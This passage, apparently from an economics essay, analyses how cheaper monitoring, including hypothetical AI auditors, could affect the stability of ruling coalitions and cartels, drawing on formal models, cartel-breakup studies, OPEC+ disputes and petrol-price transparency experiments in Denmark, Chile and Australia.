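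S ≤ r × x/(1 + x), where x = d(b − a)/(1 − d(1 − a)).

The quantity x is the largest gain the cartel could deter with the same alarms. The results below use d = 0.95.

| Alarm rate, honest ruler | Alarm rate, cheating ruler | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Largest share allies can rely on | Average life of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 28% | 10 periods |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 47% | 100 periods |
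| 10% | 30% | 5% | 2.8% | 10 periods |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 4.7% | 100 periods |

Allies who see the ruler better can rely on a larger share and rebel less often by mistake. A rebellion is less likely to succeed, however, when the ruler sees the allies better. If its chance of success falls from 50 to 5 per cent, the share the allies can rely on falls to a tenth of what it was, however well they see the ruler. The ruler then survives 95 per cent of rebellions instead of half, and rules alone afterwards. Cheap monitoring could therefore make a regime last longer while destroying the coalition that founded it.

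The calculation assumes that allies rebel even when they have little hope of winning. If they gave up instead, the ruler could take everything. The calculation also assumes that the ruler can govern after purging them, which few rulers could do unless AI took over the allies' work.

A ruler's allies may foresee the threat from a new surveillance system. If a rebellion has an even chance of success today but will have only a 5 per cent chance once the system is running, they should rebel before the ruler switches it on. Building the system could therefore be very dangerous for the ruler. In addition, factions that can't defeat one another share power in many regimes today, and one-man rule is not the usual outcome. Egorov and Sonin's survey cites work by Newson and Trebbi on China and sub-Saharan Africa that rejects the view that the winner of a power struggle takes all.

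### Coalitions that hold because everyone fears the next purge

Some coalitions can hold together even when nobody has anything to hide. In a model that Egorov and Sonin published with Daron Acemoglu in 2008, any group with a majority of the coalition's power can eliminate the rest. The survivors can then do the same to each other, so members refuse to join a purge that would leave them exposed to another.

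Suppose three members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses and all three are safe. If a fourth member with 10 units joins, the original three can safely eliminate the newcomer, because they have 12 units between them and will be stable afterwards. Adding a fifth member with 20 units makes everyone safe again. The other four have 22 units, enough to eliminate the strongest, but the member with 10 refuses because the original three would eliminate that member next.

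Egorov and Sonin use these numbers to describe the struggle after Stalin's death. Stalin had 20 units and his security chief, Beria, had 10. Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin together had 12, and they removed Beria once Stalin was gone.

If all members are equally powerful, coalitions of 1, 3, 7 or 15 are stable and those of intermediate sizes are not. Better information doesn't change this, because everyone in the model already knows everyone else's power. Better information does matter in a later version, where the leader gains one unit of power each period. If three members start with 3, 4 and 5 units and the strongest is the leader, the leader reaches 8 after three periods and can eliminate the other two, who have 7 between them. They have to replace the leader one period earlier, when the leader has 7. If their information is a period out of date, they have to act when it shows the leader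 at 6. If control of an AI monitor gave the leader three extra units at once, they would have no time to act.

### Aides and secret police

Rulers also have to decide how capable their helpers should be. In Egorov and Sonin's model of loyalty, an aide has to judge whether a challenge to the ruler is strong or weak. The aide always recognises a strong challenge, but recognises only a proportion λ of the weak ones and takes the rest for strong. Someone offers the aide a bribe to switch sides. If the ruler survives, a traitor suffers a punishment c. If the ruler falls, nobody punishes the traitor. When a fraction θ of challenges are weak, an aide who thinks a challenge is strong will switch sides for any bribe above

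c(1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ).

Suppose four in five challenges to a ruler are weak and the punishment for betrayal is 10. An aide who recognises half of the weak challenges will betray the ruler only for a bribe of more than 20, while one who recognises nine in ten will do it for anything above 4. The more capable aide is less loyal because a challenge that looks strong to them probably is strong. Demand forecasts can have a similar effect on cartel members.

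This gives rulers a reason to surround themselves with mediocre people. Egorov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou's finding that China's Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre ones. Monitoring could reduce the need for mediocre aides. If the ruler caught half of all betrayals before they did any harm, the abler aide's price would rise from 4 to 18, nearly as high as the unwatched mediocre aide's. The regime might then govern better as well as last longer. But an AI system that gave aides accurate forecasts of the ruler's chances would make them less loyal.

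Someone also has to run the monitoring. Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who relies on secret services for information in effect shares power and income with them. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model security agents who can enrich themselves either by using political influence to take some of the ruler's income or by engaging in corruption that doesn't reduce it. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive and both sides are better off when the agents can only use political influence, because opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats.

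This result suggests a fairly modest way for AI to strengthen a dictatorship. A system that searched the security service's bank records for bribes could make the ruler safer even if it never uncovered a plot. But the agents would still have political influence, and if they ran the system, they could hide their corruption from it.

### How many people a coup needs

Suppose a coup needs k plotters, and the ruler has a probability q of exposing each one before they act. If these events are independent, the plot stays secret with probability (1 − q)^k.

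| Plotters needed | 1% chance of exposing each | 5% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 34% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 70% |

Better detection hurts large plots more than small ones. If the chance of exposing each plotter rises from 1 to 30 per cent, a group of 20 goes from an 82 per cent chance of staying hidden to almost none, while a group of three still has a 34 per cent chance. A group of 20 has about the same chance when each member faces a 5 per cent risk, so technology that let three people do the work of 20 would roughly offset a rise in that risk from 5 to 30 per cent. It couldn't offset the whole rise from 1 to 30 per cent, because even a lone plotter would then have only a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden.

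The independence assumption matters a great deal. If all the plotters use one messaging system, and the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into it, the plot has a 70 per cent chance of staying secret whether it has three members or 20. If the ruler instead looks for suspicious contacts between pairs of people, larger plots are more likely to be discovered. With a 1 per cent chance of detecting each pair, a plot of three people, who form three pairs, stays secret 97 per cent of the time, while a plot of 20, who form 190 pairs, stays secret only 15 per cent of the time.

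Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose 3 of 2,000 senior officials are plotting, and a system flags 30 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it would flag about one plotter and 20 innocent people. Replacing all 21 may harm the ruler far less than a price war harms a cartel. Some arbitrariness may even help the ruler. Egorov and Sonin cite a later model by Myerson in which random purges, combined with rewards for service, give supporters the best incentives. But too many false accusations would be dangerous. If the system reviewed everyone monthly and its errors were independent, a loyal official would have a 45 per cent chance of being falsely accused within five years, and might decide that loyalty offered little protection.

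A ruler who plans to purge the allies also needs secrecy, because the purge requires people to make the arrests and one of them may talk. If the allies had a 30 per cent chance of exposing each helper, a purge that needed 20 helpers would be as hard to hide as a coup by 20 officers. Monitoring therefore favours the side that needs fewer people, as well as the side with better tools.

### How far the comparison with cartels goes

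Some of the results about cartels apply to ruling coalitions with little change. Allies who can't distinguish bad luck from cheating sometimes have to punish each other for bad luck, and they do better when their signals improve. But information can also weaken both kinds of group if members learn from it when they would gain by cheating.

The formula for the detection lag doesn't apply to coups, because a ruler has to discover a coup before it succeeds, while a cartel can still punish a cheat years later. We also can't use the formula to work out how large a ruling coalition can be. In the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, adding one member can make a stable coalition unstable, and adding another can make it stable again.

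Kandori's theorem about better signals is also less useful here, because it assumes that everyone sees the same signal and that what the players can do to each other stays the same. A system that shows only the ruler which generals are meeting violates both assumptions, since it gives the ruler private information and makes a rebellion less likely to succeed. Even if the allies shared the monitoring and could demand repayment from a ruler who took too much, as in a cartel's compensation scheme, the ruler would have little reason to pay unless they could carry out a threat of removal.

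A monitor that reported to both the ruler and the allies would most closely resemble the cartel's accountant. Medieval Italy had a loose precedent in the podestà, an official whom competing oligarchs empowered to contain their rivalry. Egorov and Sonin mention Greif's analysis of this arrangement, but also cite Guriev and Sonin's argument that oligarchs would more often choose a weak dictator, for fear that a strong one would seize their property. Members of a ruling coalition could likewise prefer a weak monitor, because anyone who gained control of a powerful one could use it against the others.

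## What ended real cartels

Cheap monitoring can make a coalition last longer only if poor monitoring would otherwise have ended it. This is hard to check for ruling cliques, but court cases, government files and company archives document many cartels. In the two collections that count cheating separately from other causes, cheating ended fewer than one cartel in ten.

### How long cartels last

In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow compared nine collections of cartels. The average life ranged from 3.7 to 10 years and was typically about five. Many cartels broke up within a year, many lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades. De Beers's diamond cartel ran for a century before its first breakdown. Levenstein and Suslow also note that more than 60 per cent of firms entering American industries left within five years, so cartels may be no more fragile than ordinary businesses.

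It is often unclear when a cartel ended. Potash producers colluded in eight spells, which a researcher could count as eight short cartels or one long, interrupted cartel. In Green and Porter's model, a price war can be part of a working cartel, so the count depends partly on which theory the researcher believes. Even the members may not know. The makers of organic peroxides, who began colluding in 1971, later disagreed about whether one cartel had ended and another had begun when they quarrelled around 1992.

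Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that the average life of a cartel had changed little in a century. Over that time, the telephone, the fax machine and email made it much cheaper for firms to exchange figures. If that were enough to make cartels last longer, their average life should have risen. But many governments also turned against cartels in that period, which could have cancelled out any gain, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the idea that cheap AI monitoring would make cartels last longer.

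### Cheating, quarrels and new competitors

The 2006 survey includes detailed histories of 19 industries, which had 50 spells of collusion in total. New competitors ended just over a third of these spells, and bargaining problems, such as quarrels over shares, ended about a quarter. The outbreak of a world war ended 15 per cent, legal action ended a little over 10 per cent, and cheating ended three spells.

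Cheating seems to play a much larger role in older collections, but they count it together with disagreement among members. The table compares the two kinds of evidence, using Levenstein and Suslow's own figures and those they took from work by Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow herself. The last column shows how much longer the average cartel would have lasted if the causes in that category had never ended a cartel. It assumes that each cartel faced a constant yearly risk of ending and that the causes were independent, so removing a share s of the endings multiplies average life by 1/(1 − s).

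| Collection | Category | Share of endings | Gain in average life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 29 international cartels | Cheating and disagreement | 59% | 142% |
| Eckbo, 23 international cartels | Cheating and disagreement | 43% | 77% |
| Griffin, 54 international cartels | Cheating and disagreement | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow, 71 cartels between the wars | Cheating and disagreement | 24% | 31% |
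| Case histories, 50 spells | Cheating alone | 6% | 6% |
| Convicted cartels, 81 | Cheating alone | 7% | 8% |

A monitor that put a complete stop to cheating would therefore have added less than a tenth to the life of the average cartel in the last two collections. The higher figures are ceilings, because they treat every disagreement as something better monitoring would have prevented. (Griffin also listed several causes for some cartels, so his share is not strictly comparable.)

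Many disagreements had nothing to do with hidden conduct. In 1908 a representative of the German bromine cartel travelled to St. Louis and told the Dow Chemical Company that the Germans would sell in the United States at half the going price unless Dow accepted their terms. Dow didn't need monitoring to learn about the price cut. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, call this kind of threat a costly signal, which a firm uses to win a larger share.

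But the case histories probably understate cheating. Successful cartels leave more records than failed ones and attract more historians, and an agreement that collapses in a month because everyone cheats may leave nothing to study. Cheating can also cause a quarrel over shares, if members who have been selling above their quotas demand larger ones.

AI might also help with bargaining, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues envisage in their design sketches. On this evidence, a cartel might gain more from a tool that helped it agree on new quotas when conditions changed than from one that caught members breaking existing quotas.

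### Eighty-one convicted cartels

The most detailed evidence comes from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Forty per cent were in chemicals, and most sold to other businesses rather than consumers. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a range of one to 29.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
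|---|---|---|
| Investigation that followed from another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other action by the authorities, including cases that began with a whistleblower | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growth of outside competitors | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Antitrust intervention of some kind ended about four in five of the cartels. In 17 of those cases, the process began when a member confessed in exchange for lighter treatment. Levenstein and Suslow count these 17 as natural deaths, meaning endings caused by members' own choices or by market forces, because the member that confessed no longer found collusion worthwhile.

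A member also defects when it reports the cartel in an application for amnesty, and this ended almost three times as many of these cartels as cheating did. On the same assumptions as before, their average life would have risen from 8.1 to about 8.7 years if cheating had never ended any of them, and to about 11.3 years if no member had applied for amnesty either. A monitor that watched lawyers' and executives' messages for signs of a confession might be more useful to a cartel than one that watched sales. But it would have to work very fast, because a member can confess before the others have time to respond.

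Firms often confessed for ordinary commercial reasons. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company facing charges over vitamins, gave evidence about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine, but kept quiet about a third, in methylglucamine. The methionine agreement no longer raised prices much, because Monsanto had refused to join and was growing quickly, whereas the two colluding firms in methylglucamine controlled the whole world market. Shell reported the European wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting in Hamburg at which members failed to agree on prices. New competition and failed bargaining may thus account for some of the endings attributed to the law in the table.

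### Which cartels survived longer

Levenstein and Suslow also estimated how various features of a cartel changed its yearly risk of ending. They treated natural death and being shut down by the authorities as separate risks, so a feature could raise one and lower the other.

A third of the cartels had agreed in advance on a compensation scheme like the one Stigler described. Their yearly risk of natural death was about a seventh of the risk for cartels without one. By contrast, the risk was about four times as high in the 19 per cent of cartels that had retaliated against a member.

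Cartel members retaliate when the cartel is already in trouble, often because they disagree about its terms, so we can't conclude that retaliation destroys cartels. The makers of pre-insulated pipes, for example, had their auditors certify each firm's yearly sales and then exchanged the certificates. They still fought when one producer, Løgstør, refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB. Prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, but the firms kept meeting. The authorities eventually learned of the cartel from Powerpipe, an outside competitor that the cartel had been trying to drive out of business.

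The pattern for compensation also has more than one explanation. Having to compensate for excess sales removes much of the reason to cheat, but members who trust each other enough to set up such a scheme might have stayed together anyway. Levenstein and Suslow think both are true. They also point out that all 81 cartels met face to face, even though cheaper ways to communicate were available, and take this as a sign of how much trust matters. An AI monitor might reduce the need for trust by checking what members say. It could also damage trust if members resented it or suspected that one of them controlled it.

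The risk of natural death was more than three times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy gives little weight to future profits (a low discount factor, in the terms of the earlier models) because it may not survive to collect them. The threat of losing those profits therefore has little effect on it, even if the other members are certain to catch it cheating.

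The number of members made no clear difference. This need not contradict the formula for the detection lag, because the formula concerns which cartels can hold together at all, and the study includes only cartels that formed. Large groups may also have needed help that small ones did not. The 2006 survey found that when many firms colluded, a trade association was usually involved.

Cartels that used a trade association to run their agreement had about a fifth of the usual risk of natural death, but two and a half times the usual risk of being caught. The association gave members a place to exchange data and settle disputes, but it also left written evidence and attracted attention. AI could change this trade-off if it did the same work for many firms without leaving the same evidence.

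### Why monitoring seemed to make no difference

About four in five of the cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices to check on one another. Levenstein and Suslow report that these exchanges had no significant effect on the risk of natural death, but don't give the estimate.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because only about 17 cartels had no monitoring. The main analysis included 32 natural deaths, and about seven of them would be expected in those 17 cartels if monitoring had no effect. A rough calculation suggests that, with numbers this small, monitoring would have had to cut the risk of natural death by more than half for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

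The cartels with no recorded monitoring were probably unusual too. Some may not have needed it because each firm could already see its rivals' prices. Others may have monitored without leaving evidence, since the researchers counted a cartel as monitoring only if they found direct proof. And no cartel in the study had anything like an AI system that could check every invoice, so we can learn little from the result about how much more a very good monitor would help than a mediocre one.

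Fragile cartels may also need monitoring the most, which could hide its benefits. Zhou (2012) tried to correct for this in *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, using 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. The paper examines what economists call the lysine strategy, after the cartel in that feed additive. Firms using it report private data such as sales and compensate one another based on the reports. A simple comparison showed no significant link between this strategy and how long a cartel lasted.

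Zhou then used the number of national languages among a cartel's members to estimate the strategy's effect on survival. The junior managers who exchange sales figures often speak only their own language, so cartels with several languages are less likely to use the strategy. If the number of languages affects survival only through the use of the strategy, it can serve as a kind of natural experiment. By this estimate, the strategy reduced the likelihood of a breakup by a factor of more than seven.

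The paper is a preliminary draft, and its main assumption is open to doubt because people who don't share a language may also find it harder to bargain and to trust each other. Zhou tried to rule out such explanations, but they are hard to exclude. The estimate also combines monitoring with compensation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. Zhou notes that another researcher using similar European data found no effect from compensation. If the result is right, it is a reason to worry about AI, because machine translation removes the barrier that kept some of these cartels from exchanging figures.

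### The jump in cartel deaths after 1995

In 1995 the lysine cartel collapsed after Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI investigate it. American and European authorities then began to pursue international cartels much more vigorously. The United States was already offering automatic amnesty to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose from roughly one a year to about two a month.

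Levenstein and Suslow estimate that a cartel's yearly risk of being ended by enforcement was more than four times as high after 1995 as before, and so was its risk of dying naturally. The rise in natural deaths makes sense because that category includes amnesty applications. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that enforcement was the leading cause of cartel death and that cartels are relatively stable without it.

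The choice of cases probably exaggerates the jump. All 81 cartels were active after 1990, so none could have ended before then. But some began in the 1970s or 1980s, and the analysis appears to count those early years as years in which they might have ended. This makes cartels in the earlier period look less likely to end than they were. The surge in amnesty applications suggests that much of the change was real, but the estimate of a fourfold rise is probably too high.

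Selection also affects the averages. Cartels that collapse quickly may never attract the authorities' attention, which would make the average life of convicted cartels longer than that of all cartels. Undiscovered cartels are also missing, and some may have lasted longer than any in the study. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang argue that tougher enforcement destroys the weakest cartels first and leaves the authorities to catch the more durable ones later. This fits the data, since the cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

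### When cartels were legal

Studies of legal cartels avoid some of these problems because researchers don't depend on prosecutors to find the cartels. Legal cartels also come closer than illegal ones to having cheap monitoring. Members could inspect each other's books, keep records and agree on fines without fear of prosecution, although in many countries they couldn't ask a court to enforce the agreement.

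The legal Japanese export cartels in the 2006 survey lasted ten years on average, with active government support. A South African cement cartel lasted 40 years. American export cartels were less durable, although a 1918 law exempted them from antitrust rules. Andrew Dick found that the median one remained active for about 5.3 years, hardly longer than many illegal cartels.

Dick's cartels also provide something close to a test of perfect monitoring. Some sold everything through a joint sales agency, so members no longer set their own prices and had little room for secret discounts. The median life of these cartels was about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped their own goods. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many in the longer-lived group weren't really fixing prices and so had less to disagree about. Dick's statistical analysis links a joint agency to a lower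 risk of failure, but half of the cartels that had one still ended within five years.

Swedish brewers provide the best evidence on the other side. They negotiated for about a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894 with better means of controlling its members. A later cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. The historian Torbjörn Lundqvist attributes the early failures partly to the high cost of supervising the agreements, and the later success to experience and a stronger brewers' association. The number of participating firms ranged from 23 to 193 over the period, and the models predict that cheaper monitoring would matter most in this kind of market.

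### Railways that cheated and sugar refiners who argued

In the late nineteenth century, railways between the American Midwest and the east coast set freight rates through a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. It is the cartel economists have studied most, and it was the shortest-lived in Levenstein and Suslow's case histories. Its spells of cooperation lasted less than two years on average, and grain brokers stored their goods in Chicago while they waited for the next price war.

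Paul MacAvoy, who studied these railways in the 1960s, argued that the cartel failed because members couldn't prevent one another from cheating. Later economists have tended to see the price wars as punishments that kept it going, as in Green and Porter's model. Competition from new lines also disrupted the cartel. If MacAvoy was right, this is a clear case in which better monitoring could have prolonged a cartel. It would also be a reason not to rely too heavily on the formula for the detection lag, which implies that a cartel of three or four large firms, like this one, should need very little monitoring. A similar pool in the American South lasted about three times as long, possibly because its lines competed less directly.

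American sugar refiners dealt with cheating very differently around 1930. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the records of their trade association, the Sugar Institute, where refiners met every week. An accused firm could dispute the facts or argue that its conduct didn't break the rules. Members kept finding ways to compete that the agreement didn't cover, and the Institute kept adding rules to stop them. Outside the South, other refiners either ignored violations or matched them, without starting a general price war.

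Much of the Institute's work was therefore deciding what counted as cheating. An AI monitor could have found more of the hidden discounts, but the refiners would still have had to agree on whether to allow a new kind of discount. They didn't need perfect compliance either. Members of the 81 convicted cartels also often tolerated a little cheating, which Levenstein and Suslow note is hard to explain with most theoretical models.

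### Lysine and vitamins

Before the lysine cartel formed, its future members had to agree on how much each would sell. Archer Daniels Midland gave its competitors a tour of its new factory to persuade them that it could produce cheaply and deserved a larger share. Dow had done nearly the same thing in 1910, and its smaller American rivals in bromine gave in almost immediately. Opening a factory to rivals gives away valuable information, so an auditor who could confirm a firm's costs without revealing anything else would make such agreements easier to reach.

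The lysine cartel had a way to deal with members who sold too much, but no defence against Whitacre, who worked at one of the companies and was informing the FBI. A system that compared sales with quotas would not have exposed him. One that read employees' messages and tracked their movements might have, but by then he could already have given the FBI enough evidence to end the cartel.

The vitamin cartels had even more elaborate controls. For vitamins A and E, Levenstein and Suslow describe four layers of management, from top executives down to regional product managers. A vitamin A producer that got ahead of its quota had to slow its sales, and if it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. In vitamin B2, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche could check its partner Takeda's sales abroad by reading Japan's official export statistics, because Takeda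 was the only cartel member producing in Japan.

These controls couldn't keep out competitors. Chinese producers increased their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. By the first half of 1994, the cartel's members had recognised that their agreement was no longer viable and decided to end it. Chinese exports were also the main reason the vitamin B1 and B2 cartels ended, although members of the B2 cartel had also been cheating. Better monitoring would have given the B6 cartel's members more precise information about each other's sales, but it would not have stopped Chinese producers from taking market share.

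Of the 81 convicted cartels, 36 per cent took steps to keep competitors out. They bought rivals, cut prices where a newcomer was selling, or refused to license technology. The makers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, agreed not to give their technology to potential Chinese competitors. AI could help a cartel spot newcomers sooner, but making them leave would still cost money.

### OPEC and cheating that everyone can see

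The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets output targets for its members. The wider group that includes Russia and other producers is known as OPEC+. Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their studies because governments pursue political influence and national economic stability as well as profit. OPEC is still useful here because a country's oil output is hard to hide. Agencies such as the International Energy Agency and the US Energy Information Administration publish their own figures, so members can learn about overproduction without an elaborate monitoring system.

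Punishing a member that cheats is much harder. The obvious response is for the other members to pump more oil, but that lowers the price for all of them. Economists have discussed whether Saudi Arabia can act as an enforcer. It is large enough to change the market by itself, but it also has a great deal to lose from low prices.

A member that wants to produce more can also leave the cartel. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC in May 2026, after decades as a member, and now competes with it from outside. According to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*, the country wanted to prioritize expanding its capacity, and the International Energy Agency expects it to produce more than 5 million barrels a day next year. Its departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to US government figures (Times of Oman, *Opec's global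 crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026).

The remaining members haven't settled their shares. OPEC+ had planned to base its 2027 targets on its first review of each member's production capacity, done by consultants. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the plan stalled at a meeting on 29 November. The review had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low, and Kazakhstan also disputes its figure. Iraq has warned that it may leave if its quota doesn't rise. Delegates said current targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027. The group postponed a decision on later targets until June, unless market conditions allow an earlier one.

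OPEC+ output in late 2026 is weak evidence of whether members are willing to comply with their targets. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most Gulf members were producing well below their targets because the conflict between Iran and the United States had disrupted exports. Many of them couldn't have exceeded their targets even if they had wanted to.

Like the chemical companies that gave factory tours, OPEC+ members had trouble agreeing on capacity. OPEC+ brought in outside experts to provide figures everyone could use, but members challenged the figures because their quotas depended on them. An AI auditor might measure capacity more accurately, but a country that stood to lose from the result would have the same reason to reject it.

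## Markets where firms could suddenly see more of their rivals

Comparing cartels with and without monitoring can mislead, because fragile cartels may need monitoring most. But sometimes a government rule, a court settlement or new software changes what firms know about each other for reasons unrelated to how well they were colluding. Economists have studied several of these changes as natural experiments, mostly in petrol markets, where detailed price data are available. They usually measure the effect on margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost. In most of these markets, nobody has shown that the firms had an agreement. They may have colluded tacitly, keeping prices high without an agreement by watching and responding to one another.

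### Concrete prices in Denmark

In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices concrete makers actually charged. The makers had public price lists but gave builders confidential discounts, typically more than a quarter of the list price. The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's prices for two grades of concrete about once a quarter. It hoped builders would shop around and push prices down.

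Instead, average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, when inflation was 1 to 2 per cent, as Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997). Around Aarhus, the second-largest city, prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Before that, firms' prices had differed from the local average by up to 30 per cent. By late 1995 they differed by 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

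Construction was recovering from a recession at the time, but this probably doesn't explain the higher prices. Concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987, when the industry produced over 50 per cent more, it used only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. Wages and energy costs barely changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much, as one would expect if the published figures caused the increase.

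The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing, so some of the increase could have been a return to normal after the recession. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, disappointed to find that actual prices were moving closer to list prices only because actual prices had gone up.

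The concrete makers' trade association could have collected the same figures, but Albaek and colleagues doubt that anyone would have believed them, since a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them. The Council solved this problem by using invoices, and so unintentionally did much of what the AI auditor in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sketch is meant to do. Its figures were about three months old when they appeared, so these firms didn't need near-instant monitoring. This fits the formula for the detection lag, because small groups can tolerate long lags and a typical builder had fewer than five plants to choose from.

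### Showing prices to buyers and to rivals

Publishing prices can also make collusion harder, because buyers who see a price cut are more likely to respond to it. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents and earn $100. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents and a fifth of its rival's customers notice and switch, it sells 1,200 litres and earns $108 a day. If half of them switch, it earns $135. Once the rival matches the cut, both stations earn $90. The table shows what the price-cutter gains before that happens.

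| Rival's customers who notice | Rival matches after 30 days | Rival matches after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | $240 | $8 |
| Half | $1,050 | $35 |

A public price website shows prices to more customers and lets the rival respond faster. If it moves the market from the top left of the table to the bottom right, the gain from cutting the price falls from $240 to $35, and prices are likely to stay high. But stations that face each other across a road probably already matched each other's prices within a day. For them, the website raises the gain from $8 to $35, which makes a price cut more tempting.

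In 2012, Chile introduced a website for petrol prices and required stations to report every price change within 15 minutes. The website covered Santiago from March and the rest of the country in stages until July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) compared regions that had joined with regions that hadn't, and found that margins rose by about 9 per cent on average. Most of the increase had appeared within a month of the last regions joining, and the estimate stayed between 8 and 11 per cent whichever city Luco left out. Margins rose at all four main brands, so a change of strategy at one company can't explain the result. However, the comparison relies on only four groups of regions and a few months in which some had joined and others hadn't.

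Margins rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by about 4 per cent in the richest. Luco also found lower margins where people looked up petrol prices most on a phone app. This supports the idea that informed buyers can lower margins by more than informed rivals raise them, but it is only a correlation, and the app data don't distinguish customers from station managers checking on their competitors. Luco estimates that the average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the website, while a driver who used it to find the cheapest nearby station saved between $8 and $38 a year.

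Other disclosure rules have lowered prices. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices at nearby stations cut margins by 20 per cent, and one of Israeli supermarkets, where prices fell several months after shops had to publish them online. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023) studied German fuel in *Whom to inform about prices?* and argue that informing buyers lowers prices more when few buyers were informed beforehand. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* that the effects of such rules varied between countries and that French prices didn't change notably.

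A cartel's AI monitor would inform the members but not the buyers. A public website informs both sellers and buyers, so its average effect on prices may understate how much private monitoring could raise them.

### Petrol stations that took years to coordinate

Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have been able to see all their rivals' prices since January 2001, when the state government introduced a programme called Fuelwatch. Each station submits its prices for the next day by 2 pm, the government puts them online from 2.30 pm, and the station must charge those prices for 24 hours. Only 10 to 15 per cent of shoppers use the website on a given day, but rival stations can see any price cut before it takes effect.

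Perth's petrol prices jump, then fall a little each day until the next jump. For eight years after Fuelwatch, the government's price website, began, the jumps came on different days of the week. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, found that in April 2009 stations began to raise prices on Thursdays, and that from March 2010 they also settled on cuts of about 2 cents a day between jumps. BP, the largest retailer, led the change by experimenting with prices to see whether the others would follow. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices*, BP raised prices at around fifteen of its stations on Wednesdays, and rivals who saw this on the website followed on Thursdays.

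Average margins rose from 4.85 to 10.01 Australian cents a litre, partly because of a national trend. Compared with other Australian cities, Perth's margins rose by 19 to 64 per cent, depending on the period used. Byrne and de Roos found no major change in market structure, demand or policy that could explain the shift.

The stations in Perth had perfect information about prices for eight years before they made full use of it, so poor monitoring clearly wasn't what had held coordination back. They lacked a shared understanding of what to do. The daily price rule may have helped them once they began coordinating. Germany introduced a similar restriction in April 2026, allowing stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) reports that petrol margins then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. That result covers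 only two weeks on either side of the change, during an energy crisis. The rule also made prices more predictable rather than more visible.

In Melbourne, the large petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a company that collected each subscriber's prices every 15 or 30 minutes and shared them with the others. Drivers couldn't see these data. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes David Byrne's research on how six retailers used the platform between 2007 and 2013. Coles and BP raised their prices first and let smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, win extra customers for a few hours before following. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer cut its prices, in one case to below wholesale cost for four weeks.

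The retailers took about five years to reach a stable arrangement, which left margins about 30 per cent higher than at the start. Nearly instant monitoring didn't prevent a long quarrel over market shares, the same kind of problem that ended many of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case histories. But it did let the retailers bargain without talking, whereas organisers of Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate, according to Byrne.

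### When one retailer lost its view of the others

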